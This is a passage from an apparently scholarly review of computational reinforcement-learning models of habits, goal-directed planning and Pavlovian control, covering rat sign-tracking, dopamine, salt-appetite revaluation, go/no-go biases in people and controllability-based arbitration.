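All these accounts treat a habit as a cached value. Collingwood (2025), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, points out that this conflicts with the experimental definition, in which a habit is a link between a stimulus and a response that doesn't depend on reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a model in 2019 that removes reward from habit altogether. The strength H of a habit changes only when the animal acts:

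H ← H + α(c − H)

Here *c* is 1 if the animal has just performed the action in that situation and 0 if it did something else, and α is a learning rate. With α at 0.1, ten presses in a row raise H from 0 to 0.65, and fifty raise it to 0.995, whether or not any of them brings food. Food matters only at the beginning, when it gives the goal-directed system a reason to press. The model still has an arbitrator, which gives habit more influence when the action has little effect on how much reward arrives. This lets the model explain why interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules.

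People and animals tend to repeat their choices. In the 2011 experiment, players favored the first choice they had made on the previous trial, whether or not it had been rewarded. Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody trained rats on a version of the two-step task and reported in 2017 that planning and simple tendencies such as repetition explained most of the rats' behavior, with little need for cached values. More recent analyses often measure repetition separately. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), for instance, fits one weight for planned value, one for cached value and one for repetition.

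The strongest support comes from an experiment that Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues published in 2025, in which mice learned to move left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part, tracked the difference between the movement the mouse made and the movement that the sound usually led to (*c* − H in the equation above), rather than the reward prediction error. By manipulating this signal, the researchers could strengthen the link between a sound and a movement without changing the reward. In their model, the signal alone could not teach a mouse which movement earns a reward, but combined with an ordinary reward signal, it made the learned response more stable.

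Miller and colleagues assign learning about reward to a goal-directed system, but the mouse results are also compatible with a cached value alongside value-free repetition. Not all repetition is habit, either. When Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues explained their task, people planned more but also repeated their choices more, regardless of reward. The explanation gave them no extra practice, so some of the repetition was probably part of a strategy.

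### Actions that run as a block

In 2012 and 2013, Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed instead that actions an animal often performs in the same order join into a single unit, like the movements of tying a shoelace. A goal-directed system still decides whether to start the sequence, based on what the whole sequence usually brings. Once it has started, the animal carries on without checking whether each step still makes sense. An overtrained rat with no cached value for pressing might therefore still press for an unwanted pellet, because pressing has become part of a larger unit.

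Unlike cached values, this predicts that players on the two-step task will tend to repeat a rewarded sequence of choices even when the first choice leads to a different screen. Suppose a player chooses left, lands on the blue screen, chooses right and wins. If the player then chooses left again but lands on the pink screen, the player should still tend to choose right, although right on the pink screen is a different symbol that has earned nothing. Dezfouli and Balleine found this tendency in people after rewarded trials, and people made the second response faster when they carried it over in this way.

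Action sequences cannot easily explain the 2011 results, because the symbols in that experiment changed sides at random, so no fixed series of key presses could have formed. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) tested the two explanations against each other and found evidence for both in the same people. People therefore probably use action sequences in addition to cached values.

### One system that plans and then looks up the rest

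Arbitration is necessary only if two complete systems compete. An animal that plans a few steps ahead and then uses a cached value for the rest, as chess players do, follows a single method. Keramati and colleagues called this method "plan-until-habit" in 2016, and Okitsu and Sakai used it in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) to simulate habit formation without an arbitrator.

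Their simulated animal searches a fixed number of steps ahead, D, adds up the rewards it foresees, and then adds a cached value V for the situation it would reach:

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴰr_D + γᴰ⁺¹V

It does this for every possible series of actions and uses the best result. The animal learns V by temporal-difference learning and learns what each action leads to with a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

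Okitsu and Sakai trained the simulated animals to press a lever for between 1 and 40 sessions of 30 minutes. Food became available every 30 seconds on average. They then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1 and tested the animals for five minutes, with ten animals for each length of training. The longer the training, the less the animals reduced their pressing. Animals trained for 25 sessions still pressed less after the change, even when the researchers switched off all further learning, so the drop did not come from new experience with the lever. The model also reproduces Pavlovian-instrumental transfer.

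The model's settings stay fixed throughout training. The animal soon learns what pressing leads to, but V takes many sessions to learn because it sums rewards over a long future. As V grows, it can hide the effect of devaluation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose γ is 0.9, the animal searches two steps beyond the present one, and the food comes at the end of the search. After devaluation, the food contributes −0.81. Early in training, V is close to 0, so pressing looks bad. If V has grown to 2 after long training, it contributes 0.9³ × 2 = 1.46, which brings the total value of pressing to 0.65. The animal then presses if the alternatives are worth less, even though it correctly predicts the unpleasant food.

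A single system can also explain some of the evidence for two. Damage to the part that stores V would leave only the search and make the animal goal-directed, while damage to the search would leave only V. Bouton's finding that a new chamber restores goal-directed control would fit if V depended partly on features of the old chamber. The effect of an unexpected meal in the home cage is harder to explain, since the meal should change neither the search nor V. Okitsu and Sakai compared the model's general pattern with animal experiments but did not fit the model to animals' behavior, so their result shows only that habits could form without an arbitrator.

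The successor representation, another single-system alternative to arbitration, stores predicted outcomes but not their values. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported evidence consistent with it in 2017: people adjusted better to changes in rewards than to changes in the transitions between situations. A pure planner would have adjusted equally well to both. But people did adjust somewhat to changed transitions, which a pure successor representation could not do without new experience.

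### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Every account here predicts that long practice makes an animal less sensitive to devaluation, so demonstrating that effect again would not help choose between them. The table lists experiments for which their predictions differ.

| Experiment | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Have animals perform an action equally often for large or small rewards, then devalue the reward | Equal persistence favors value-free repetition | More persistence after large rewards favors cached values |
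| Give people long practice with transitions that are a known coin toss | Continued planning favors the variance rule of 2005 | A shift to cached values favors reliability based on prediction errors |
| Multiply every reward in a session by five | No change in planning favors a cost in time | More planning favors a fixed cost in effort |
| Change the cue between two practiced actions | Carrying on with the old second action favors sequences | Choosing correctly for the new cue favors separate cached values |
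| Use one action that brings a near reward and later a distant one, and devalue each in turn | A response only to the near change favors plan-until-habit | A similar response to both favors arbitration between complete systems |

The third experiment works because Keramati and colleagues value the time spent searching by the reward the animal could have earned in it. If every reward grows fivefold, the benefit of searching and the reward given up grow together. Kool and colleagues raised the stakes on only a few trials, which increases the benefit much more than the reward given up, so their result fits both accounts.

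In 2016, Keramati and colleagues tested people on a task with three steps instead of two. Their choices fitted a model that plans a limited number of steps ahead and then uses a cached value, and under time pressure they planned fewer steps ahead. A single system can therefore explain how people combine planning with cached values, but something still has to set how far ahead they plan. The prefrontal regions that track reliability might do this. Researchers could test this by stimulating those regions during a three-step task and seeing whether people change how far ahead they plan or how much weight they give to planning at every depth.

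## Since 2011: how cues that predict reward gain control over behavior

Pavlovian control may be as divided as instrumental control. Much of the evidence comes from a procedure in which a lever slides into a rat's chamber and withdraws after about eight seconds. A food pellet then drops into a nearby tray, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait for the pellet.

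Many rats both sign-track and goal-track. *Individual Variation in Intrinsic Neuronal Properties of Nucleus Accumbens Core and Shell* (2025) uses a score from −1 for pure goal-tracking to +1 for pure sign-tracking. The score averages three comparisons between lever and tray: how often the rat touches each, how soon, and on what share of trials. Suppose a rat presses the lever 30 times and enters the tray 10 times, for a score of (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5. It reaches the lever four seconds sooner than the tray, which counts as 0.4. It touches the lever on 90 percent of trials and the tray on 30 percent, for a score of 0.6. The average is 0.5, the minimum for a sign-tracker. Of 31 rats scored this way, 10 were sign-trackers, 7 were goal-trackers and 14 fell in between.

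### Dopamine and two kinds of approach

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) used these differences to compare two theories of dopamine. In one, a burst of dopamine signals the prediction error. In the other, dopamine gives a cue "incentive salience", which makes the cue itself attractive. The lever predicts food for both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, but it attracts mainly the sign-trackers.

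Researchers studied two lines of rats, one bred for high activity in unfamiliar places and the other for low activity. Rats from the active line become sign-trackers, and rats from the other line become goal-trackers. Both groups learned their responses equally fast, so the lever seemed to predict food equally well for each. But when the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear without food, the sign-trackers worked harder for it.

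Flagel and colleagues recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, over six sessions in five rats of each line. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, which fits the prediction-error theory. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food persisted even though they had learned to expect it. Six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers from ordinary stock showed the same two patterns, so selective breeding had not created the difference.

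The researchers also gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven training sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of approach. In an eighth session without it, the sign-tracking line still did not approach the lever, while the goal-tracking line approached the tray about as much as undrugged rats did. The goal-trackers had evidently learned under the drug but could not show it. But this test used only the bred lines, which also differ in sensitivity to drugs that act on dopamine.

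James, Pennington and colleagues (2015), in *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning*, tested mice with a genetic change that cuts dopamine bursts to about 30 percent of normal. The change impaired learning to press a lever for food, but not sign-tracking or goal-tracking, perhaps because the remaining bursts were enough. As evidence that bursts do matter, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) cites the finding that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons during the cue disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but spares goal-tracking. The review favors incentive salience over prediction error as the explanation.

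### A separate value for each object

Prediction errors could still explain the goal-trackers' dopamine if rats learn a value for each object rather than for each situation. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues built a model on this idea in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) and later adapted the model to pigeons. A simulated rat goal-tracks when the planning system has more weight than the cached values of the lever and the tray, and sign-tracks when it has less.

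The lever appears only before food, so its value can rise until the food is no longer surprising. The tray is always present, and its value falls when the rat checks it between pellets and finds it empty, so the next pellet is again better than expected. If a pellet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the rat checks the empty tray once between pellets, the tray's value settles at 0.44 just before each pellet. Every pellet then produces a prediction error of 0.56, however long training lasts.

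The model also reproduces the flupenthixol experiment, because its planning system learns without reward prediction errors. Lesaint and colleagues also tried extending the 2006 model with a Pavlovian pull toward the lever. This extension reproduced the two kinds of approach, but not the dopamine recordings or the drug's effects.

Their model predicts that shorter gaps between trials will make goal-tracking more common, because rats have less time to find the tray empty. This is consistent with earlier experiments that found less sign-tracking with shorter gaps. The model fits less well with the effects of injecting flupenthixol into the accumbens of trained rats, which reduced sign-tracking but left goal-tracking unchanged, whereas in the model goal-tracking increased.

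If sign-tracking depends on cached values, it should continue after the reward is devalued. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that it does. But Derman and colleagues found that devaluation did affect sign-tracking, and *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* (2025) cites this finding as evidence that an expectation of the outcome drives sign-tracking.

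### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

A change in an animal's body can change how attractive a cue is before the animal learns anything new about the outcome. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed this in 12 rats. Tubes delivered liquid directly into the rats' mouths without the rats having to do anything. One lever, with its own sound, came before a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

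After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium shortage, a state these rats had never experienced.

The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without liquid. As soon as the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. The rats tasted the salt again only after this test, and they now responded with the tongue movements that rats make to pleasant tastes.

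Some days later, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test day. Most of the rats had earlier gone through the lever-and-tray procedure, and the salt lever became attractive to both the former sign-trackers and the former goal-trackers.

A cached value cannot produce this change. If the salt is worth −1, the lever's cached value after 50 pairings is also close to −1. The cache does not record that salt caused this, so a need for sodium does not change it. Presenting the lever without salt would gradually raise its value toward 0 but could not make it positive, whereas the rats were attracted to the lever the first time they saw it while they needed sodium.

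*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) had already proposed that the state of the body adjusts a cue's learned value. Robinson and Berridge used a version that works roughly like this:

V = r + log κ + γv(next)

Here V is the cue's current attraction, r is the learned value of the immediate outcome, and κ (kappa) represents the state of the body. At κ = 1, log κ is 0 and the learned value stays the same. If nothing follows the salt, changing the lever's value from −1 to 1 requires log κ to be 2. But the same adjustment would raise the value of the lever that predicted nothing from 0 to 2, yet the rats continued to ignore that lever.

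Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the brain must know which outcome a cue predicts before it can adjust the right value. They infer that Pavlovian prediction can be model-based, meaning that the lever predicts a salty taste and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's current need. Remembering how good the outcome had been would not be enough, because every memory these rats had of the strong salt was unpleasant.

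Dayan and Berridge did not have a complete algorithm for this calculation. The calculation may not require sophisticated planning, since rats without a neocortex can also revalue what they have learned about salt when they need sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a later model that adds a measure of how far the body is from its normal balance.

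Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons normally became less active when rats tasted salt, but responded more strongly to salt than to sugar after the rats were depleted of sodium. Its authors knew of no other food that could be either punishing or rewarding depending on the body's needs.

The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that sign-tracking depends only on cached object values. Dayan and Berridge suggest that bodily needs may change a cue's value more directly than an aversion caused by illness does. They also propose that long training can make a prediction less specific. A cue that once predicted watermelon might come to predict only something juicy, so becoming ill after eating watermelon would no longer reduce the cue's appeal. The animal would then seem to rely on a cached value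 even though it still predicted a kind of outcome.

When an animal's state changes, its instrumental actions often do not change until it has tasted the outcome in the new state. Dayan and Berridge offer a possible reason based on the 2005 uncertainty rule. To work for salt, a rat must predict both what its action will produce and how valuable the salt now is. A Pavlovian response does not require the first prediction, so model-based Pavlovian control might involve less uncertainty.

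### Cues that strengthen other actions

Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a cue that predicts reward makes an animal work harder, takes two forms. For example, a rat learns to press a left lever for pellets and a right lever for sugar water, and separately learns that a tone predicts pellets. The experimenter then sounds the tone while neither lever produces food.

Transfer is outcome-specific if the tone increases pressing on the left lever in particular, because that lever earned the food the tone predicts. In general transfer, a cue for one food increases work for a different one. Neither effect can be a habit of pressing in response to the tone, because the tone has never accompanied lever pressing before. Specific transfer depends on the basolateral nucleus of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, and general transfer depends on the amygdala's central nucleus.

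Specific transfer can continue when the rat no longer wants the food. Dayan and Berridge describe experiments by Peter Holland in which a cue for a devalued food still increased the action that had earned that food, although the rats put their heads into the food dish less. A cached value alone could not explain why the cue increased that particular action, but a full model-based calculation should have taken the food's lower value into account. The cue apparently signaled which food to expect but not its current value.

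Researchers usually attribute general transfer to cached value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a vague prediction, such as "tasty food", could have the same effect. If so, a food cue should make an animal work harder for other foods but not for very different rewards, such as drugs.

Dopamine affects how strongly cues motivate behavior. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found that the dopamine blocker flupenthixol prevented a cue from increasing either approach to the food or instrumental responding. But rats given dopamine blockers can still learn a food's new value by tasting it.

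Depending partly on the cue, a prediction of food can strengthen the rewarded act, as in transfer, or prompt a competing one, as in the Brelands' pigs. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking. A visible object can draw a rat away from the rewarded act because the rat can grab it, which is not possible with a sound.

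The two effects are harder to separate when the cue predicts a threat. A cue for shock can reduce lever pressing for food either by weakening the rat's motivation or by making the rat freeze, so that it cannot press. Okitsu and Sakai's single-system model reproduces transfer, so transfer is less direct evidence of a separate Pavlovian controller than a competing response is.

### When sign-tracking costs rats their food

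Omission schedules test the competing response directly. Erica Townsend and colleagues at Dartmouth College used one in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance*. Their rats first had 12 sessions in which a lever appeared 25 times for ten seconds, followed each time by a pellet. In the next seven sessions, moving the lever canceled the pellet, and rats that received no active drug shifted from biting the lever to sniffing and lightly touching it.

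Before the first five omission sessions, some rats received a drug that blocked one of two types of receptor for acetylcholine, a chemical that influences dopamine release in the accumbens. Each experiment had 18 rats, including the comparison group. Rats with blocked nicotinic receptors at first kept moving the lever more than the comparison rats did, but later paid it less attention and visited the tray more. Rats with blocked muscarinic receptors changed to gentler contact sooner. Neither drug significantly changed how many pellets the rats earned.

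In a third experiment, rats received pellets whether or not they moved the lever, and blocking nicotinic receptors had no significant effect on lever pressing. Townsend and colleagues concluded that acetylcholine mainly affects how rats adapt their response to a cue when the rules change. They note a parallel in transfer experiments, where blocking nicotinic receptors strengthened a cue's tendency to increase lever pressing and blocking muscarinic receptors weakened it.

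Reward may have helped maintain the sniffing, as it may have maintained the pigeons' approach to the key. The rats had also learned to sign-track before the omission schedule began. But the change from biting to sniffing shows that a cue can remain attractive while the consequences of touching it change how the animal responds.

### One Pavlovian controller or several?

If a controller is any learning process that experiments can distinguish, there is a good case that animals have more than one. Blocking dopamine receptors with flupenthixol prevented Flagel and colleagues' rats from learning to sign-track, but not from learning to goal-track. *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Inhibiting this pathway between two deep brain regions reduced approach to the tray but not to the lever.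 The effect depended on the type of rat, and it was on the expression of learned responses, whereas flupenthixol affected learning.

Goal-tracking may not be Pavlovian. A goal-tracker waits where food will arrive, as a planner would, and Dayan and Berridge suggest that instrumental expectations or habits may contribute. Experimenters could test this by canceling the pellet whenever a rat visits the tray before the lever withdraws. An instrumental learner should learn to wait, whereas a rat under Pavlovian control should keep going to the tray early and losing food.

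One argument for a single controller is that a prediction of food may trigger the rat's approach, whether to the lever or the tray, regardless of what the approach achieves. Dayan and Berridge suggest that Pavlovian and instrumental control might use the same model-based knowledge and differ only in how they turn it into action. The salt lever attracted both former sign-trackers and former goal-trackers, and many rats show both kinds of approach. These findings are easier to explain with a shared process that can direct behavior to different places than with two fixed types of animal.

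"Pavlovian" therefore still describes one way that predictions control behavior, but animals can learn those predictions in more than one way. The single cached average in the 2006 model can explain a pigeon's counterproductive pecking, but not why a rat approaches a lever that has only predicted a disgusting taste.

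## Since 2012: when innate responses override learned choices in people

In most experiments on Pavlovian control in people, participants choose whether to press a button. Predicting a reward should encourage pressing, much as it makes a pigeon peck, and predicting a loss should discourage it. To detect these effects, experimenters need a task in which participants must sometimes hold back to win a reward and sometimes press to avoid a loss.

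### Four pictures and one choice

In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012), Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues gave 47 adults a go/no-go task. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract pictures, and then a circle appeared on the left or right of the screen. They had one second to press the button for that side ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"). They knew that either choice could be correct and that chance affected the outcomes, but they had to discover what each picture meant.

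| Condition | Correct choice | Outcome of correct choice | Outcome of incorrect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | 80% chance of winning £1 | 20% chance of winning £1 |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | 20% chance of losing £1 | 80% chance of losing £1 |
| No-go to win | Withhold | 80% chance of winning £1 | 20% chance of winning £1 |
| No-go to avoid losing | Withhold | 20% chance of losing £1 | 80% chance of losing £1 |

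A purely instrumental learner should learn to press or withhold equally well whether the aim is to win or to avoid a loss. Over 60 trials with each picture, the participants were more accurate at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, but more accurate at withholding to avoid a loss than at withholding to win. Overall, they did better when pressing was correct, but about equally well with wins and losses. Only 26 of the 47 met the experimenters' standard for learning the whole task, which included at least 80 percent correct choices in every condition during the second half.

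The no-go-to-win condition resembles the omission schedule used with pigeons, because the picture predicts money and pressing usually forfeits it. In a 2014 review, *Action versus valence in decision making*, Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues report that some people did much worse than chance in this condition. People given full instructions and plenty of practice chose correctly on over 95 percent of trials, but still pressed more slowly when they faced a possible loss.

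Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of the choices. In the best one, each action has a weight W that determines how likely the person is to choose it:

W(press) = Q(press) + b + πV

W(withhold) = Q(withhold)

As in the 2006 pigeon model, Q is the learned value of an action and V is the average outcome. The constant b is a general tendency to press. The parameter π works much like the Pavlovian weight ω, except that raising it does not reduce the influence of the learned values. A softmax rule, with some random errors, turns the weights into choices.

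Suppose a person has learned the correct odds and has chosen correctly on 90 percent of trials so far. With invented values of 0.2 for b and 0.5 for π, the weights are:

| Condition | V | W(press) | W(withhold) | Lead of the correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | 0.74 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| Go to avoid losing | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.80 | 0.67 |
| No-go to win | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
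| No-go to avoid losing | −0.26 | −0.73 | −0.20 | 0.53 |

Without b and π, the correct choice would lead by 0.6 in every condition. In no-go to win, each win from not pressing strengthens the pull to press, as it did for the pigeon. In go to avoid losing, V stays negative even for someone who always presses, because a fifth of those presses still lose money.

The winning model predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance. A model with separate sensitivities to wins and losses, but no Pavlovian term, fitted less well. The general tendency to press could not explain the results alone either, because it would have helped or hurt performance equally whether people stood to win or lose money.

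### Biased responses or biased learning?

The same pattern could arise from unequal learning, if wins strengthen pressing more than they strengthen withholding, and losses discourage withholding less than they discourage pressing. Suppose the usual learning rate is 0.2, but the rate for a win after a press is 0.3. In no-go to win, where pressing wins on 20 percent of trials, the value of pressing would settle around 0.27 instead of 0.2. If the rate for a loss after withholding is only 0.1, the value of withholding in go to avoid losing would settle around −0.67 instead of −0.8. In both cases people would overvalue the wrong action, even without any Pavlovian bias at the moment of choice.

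Swart and colleagues (2017) found that biased learning explained part of the effect, and de Boer and colleagues (2019) found that it could explain all of it. In *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm that learning is biased. They gave 28 people feedback half a second after the screen confirmed each choice, and another 28 people feedback after 6.5 seconds. Learning from delayed feedback seems to rely less on the striatum, where many researchers locate the bias, so the team also expected the delay to weaken the bias.

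Both groups showed the bias, with no significant difference between them, although the data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. A model with a Pavlovian bias in responding fitted better than one with a bias in learning, but the margin was small (an average of 2.55 points per person on a standard measure of fit), and some participants' choices fitted the biased-learning model better. If learning were biased, an early brain response to feedback, measured with EEG, should have differed between outcomes of pressing and outcomes of withholding, but it did not differ reliably.

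Participants' reactions to single outcomes gave mixed evidence for biased learning. They repeated a rewarded press more often than a rewarded decision to withhold, which fits this account but could also come from a general tendency to press. After a loss, they abandoned withholding more often than pressing, the opposite of what biased learning predicts. Vahedi and colleagues also point out that people show the bias after learning by watching someone else, so their own rewarded presses cannot have caused it.

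In another 2026 experiment, *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, Pang, Zhou and colleagues found both biases in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and in healthy volunteers. In each group, the best model combined biased responding with biased learning. Among models with only one bias, those with biased learning fitted better.

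As in Swart's task, the left button was correct for some pictures and the right button for others. A Pavlovian bias should encourage pressing in general, while learning from a win should strengthen the particular button that produced it, so using two buttons makes the biases easier to tell apart. That might explain why Vahedi and colleagues did not detect biased learning, but de Boer and colleagues had found it with the standard task. The evidence for some Pavlovian influence on responding is fairly good, while how much biased learning contributes seems to vary between tasks and people.

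### Innate responses when actions make little difference

In the 2012 model, the strength of the Pavlovian influence on each person's choices is constant. Dorfman and Gershman proposed in 2019 that it changes as people learn whether their actions affect the outcome. Daw and colleagues had already proposed that control shifts between habit and planning depending on which is more reliable, and Dorfman and Gershman's rule extends this idea to Pavlovian and instrumental control.

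The Pavlovian predictor learns one probability for each picture, while the instrumental predictor learns one for each combination of picture and action. The instrumental predictor can describe more situations, but each of its estimates is based on less data. When data are scarce, it can wrongly attribute chance outcomes to the action, an error called overfitting. If actions make no difference, the extra detail has no benefit to offset this error.

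Suppose someone has seen a picture four times. Two presses both earned money, and two decisions to withhold earned nothing. If the person began by treating every probability as equally likely, the Pavlovian estimate is now 0.5, and the instrumental estimate for pressing is 0.75. The next outcome tests both predictions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that outcomes are uncontrollable change by the ratio of the probabilities that the two predictors gave to what happened:

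- After a reward, the odds are multiplied by 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds.
- After no reward, they are multiplied by 0.5 / 0.25, or 2.

If pressing has no effect and reward comes half the time, these changes favor the Pavlovian predictor on average. If pressing really earns money on 75 percent of trials, the same changes favor the instrumental predictor. Dorfman and Gershman add up the logarithms of the ratios to get a running total L, and convert it into a Pavlovian weight:

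w = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The weight w is the probability that the person's actions do not affect the outcome. If L is 0 before the trial above, w is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 after a reward and rises to 0.67 after no reward. The person then chooses using a weighted average:

V(press) = (1 − w) × instrumental estimate for pressing + w × Pavlovian estimate

V(withhold) = (1 − w) × instrumental estimate for withholding

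As in the earlier models, the Pavlovian estimate adds value only to pressing.

Dorfman and Gershman tested this online with rewards but no punishments. Participants saw three colored squares. Pressing for the first and withholding for the second each earned a reward 75 percent of the time. The third square was a decoy used to vary how much control people had. In the low-control condition, it produced a reward on 50 percent of trials, while in the high-control condition, pressing for it earned a reward 80 percent of the time. The experimenters measured the bias on the other two squares by subtracting accuracy at withholding from accuracy at pressing.

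In the first experiment, 185 people each had one of the decoys, and in the second, 129 people had both in separate blocks. The bias was stronger with low control in both experiments, but the effects were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations). A general habit of pressing could not explain this, since pressing was rewarded more often in the high-control condition. The bias shrank with practice, and a model with a changing weight fitted better than one with a fixed weight.

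These figures exclude about 30 percent of the people recruited, including anyone who scored below 30 percent in any one condition. That rule would remove someone who nearly always pressed when withholding was correct, so the main analysis may have left out some of the most biased participants.

Hartley reports a more direct test, which also included losses, in *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences*. Ninety people aged 8 to 27 decided whether to press a button for robots that could give or take tickets. In one condition, the correct choice produced the better outcome 80 percent of the time. In the other, the better outcome came half the time whatever the person did. Across the whole sample, the bias was stronger when people had no control, but when Hartley divided the participants by age, the difference was significant only among those aged 13 to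 17. The experiment therefore provides weak support for the rule in adults.

### Looking for the weight in the brain

If the brain calculates something like w, its activity might change with w from trial to trial. In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (2021), Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh reanalyzed EEG recordings from 34 adults and the brain scans from the 2012 experiment. The changing-weight model fitted the choices in both data sets better than the fixed-weight model or the original 2012 model.

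The EEG analysis focused on theta waves (four to eight cycles per second) over the middle of the frontal cortex. Earlier work had linked stronger theta waves there to resisting Pavlovian responses. Gershman and colleagues found weaker theta waves on trials with a high w than on trials with a low w, as expected if the waves accompany instrumental control. The difference was barely statistically significant.

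In the scans, the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps people hold back a response, was more active for pictures that required withholding than for those that required pressing when w was high. The difference was not significant when w was low. In the original analysis, people who learned all four conditions had shown more activity there when they had to withhold, while the others had not. The region may therefore help people restrain a Pavlovian urge.

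Unexpectedly, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower in the frontal lobes, increased with w, although most earlier research had linked greater activity there to more control. Every picture in both data sets had a correct choice throughout, and Gershman and colleagues inferred changes in perceived control from each person's choices and outcomes. The results therefore show that brain activity can vary with the model's weight, but not what happens when someone actually loses control.

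### A fear weight that follows recent errors

A Pavlovian response can also protect an animal while it is still learning which actions are dangerous. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 1. Some squares caused pain, scored as −0.1, and a tenth of moves went in the wrong direction.

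The agent's instrumental system learned from rewards and pain together. A separate Pavlovian fear system learned only from pain and encouraged moves away from it. Because it ignored rewards, a later gain could not erase its record of a painful place. A weight ω combined the two systems, as in the 2006 model, but Mahajan and colleagues let it change with the size of recent prediction errors:

Ω ← (1 − a)Ω + a|δ|

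ω = the smaller of κΩ and 1

δ is the prediction error, and the vertical bars remove its sign, so good and bad surprises count equally. Ω is a running average of these unsigned errors. The parameter a sets how quickly Ω changes, and κ converts Ω into a weight. In the main simulation κ was 6.5, so an average error of 0.1 gave a weight of 0.65.

Mahajan and colleagues totaled the agent's pain over 1,000 attempts to measure safety and its steps to measure efficiency. Of the fixed weights they compared, 0.5 was the safest but required more steps than a weaker weight. At 0.9, the agent avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal and did badly on both measures. The changing weight was almost as safe as a fixed 0.5 and much more efficient, because fear had more influence early on and less as the agent learned the grid. It settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the occasional wrong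 moves continued to cause errors.

Mahajan and colleagues chose the parameters a and κ separately for each grid, so the simulations show that suitable settings exist but not that an animal could find them before exploring. Mahajan and colleagues also acknowledge that an instrumental system that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly without a separate fear system.

In a second simulation, fear did lasting harm. A T-shaped maze had a reward of 0.1 on the left and a reward of 1 on the right, beyond squares that inflicted at least 0.5 in pain. After allowing for delay, the right side was slightly better. An agent without the fear system reached both rewards about equally often. When the fixed weight on fear was higher, the agent explored the right side less and learned less about the reward there.

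### Jellyfish that become controllable

To test whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues put 28 adults in virtual reality with jellyfish of four colors. On each of 240 trials, participants either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back, and then sometimes received a painful electric shock. A Pavlovian response to the threat should favor pulling back, even when touching is safer.

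| Jellyfish | First 120 trials | Last 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First | Touching avoids shock 80% of the time | Same |
| Second | Pulling back avoids shock 80% of the time | Same |
| Third | Shock half the time, whatever the person does | Touching avoids shock 80% of the time |
| Fourth | Shock half the time, whatever the person does | Pulling back avoids shock 80% of the time |

The participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from choosing at random. A model in which the fear weight followed recent errors fitted their choices better than one with a fixed weight. It also fitted best when Mahajan and colleagues included reaction times. The estimated weight fell over the session.

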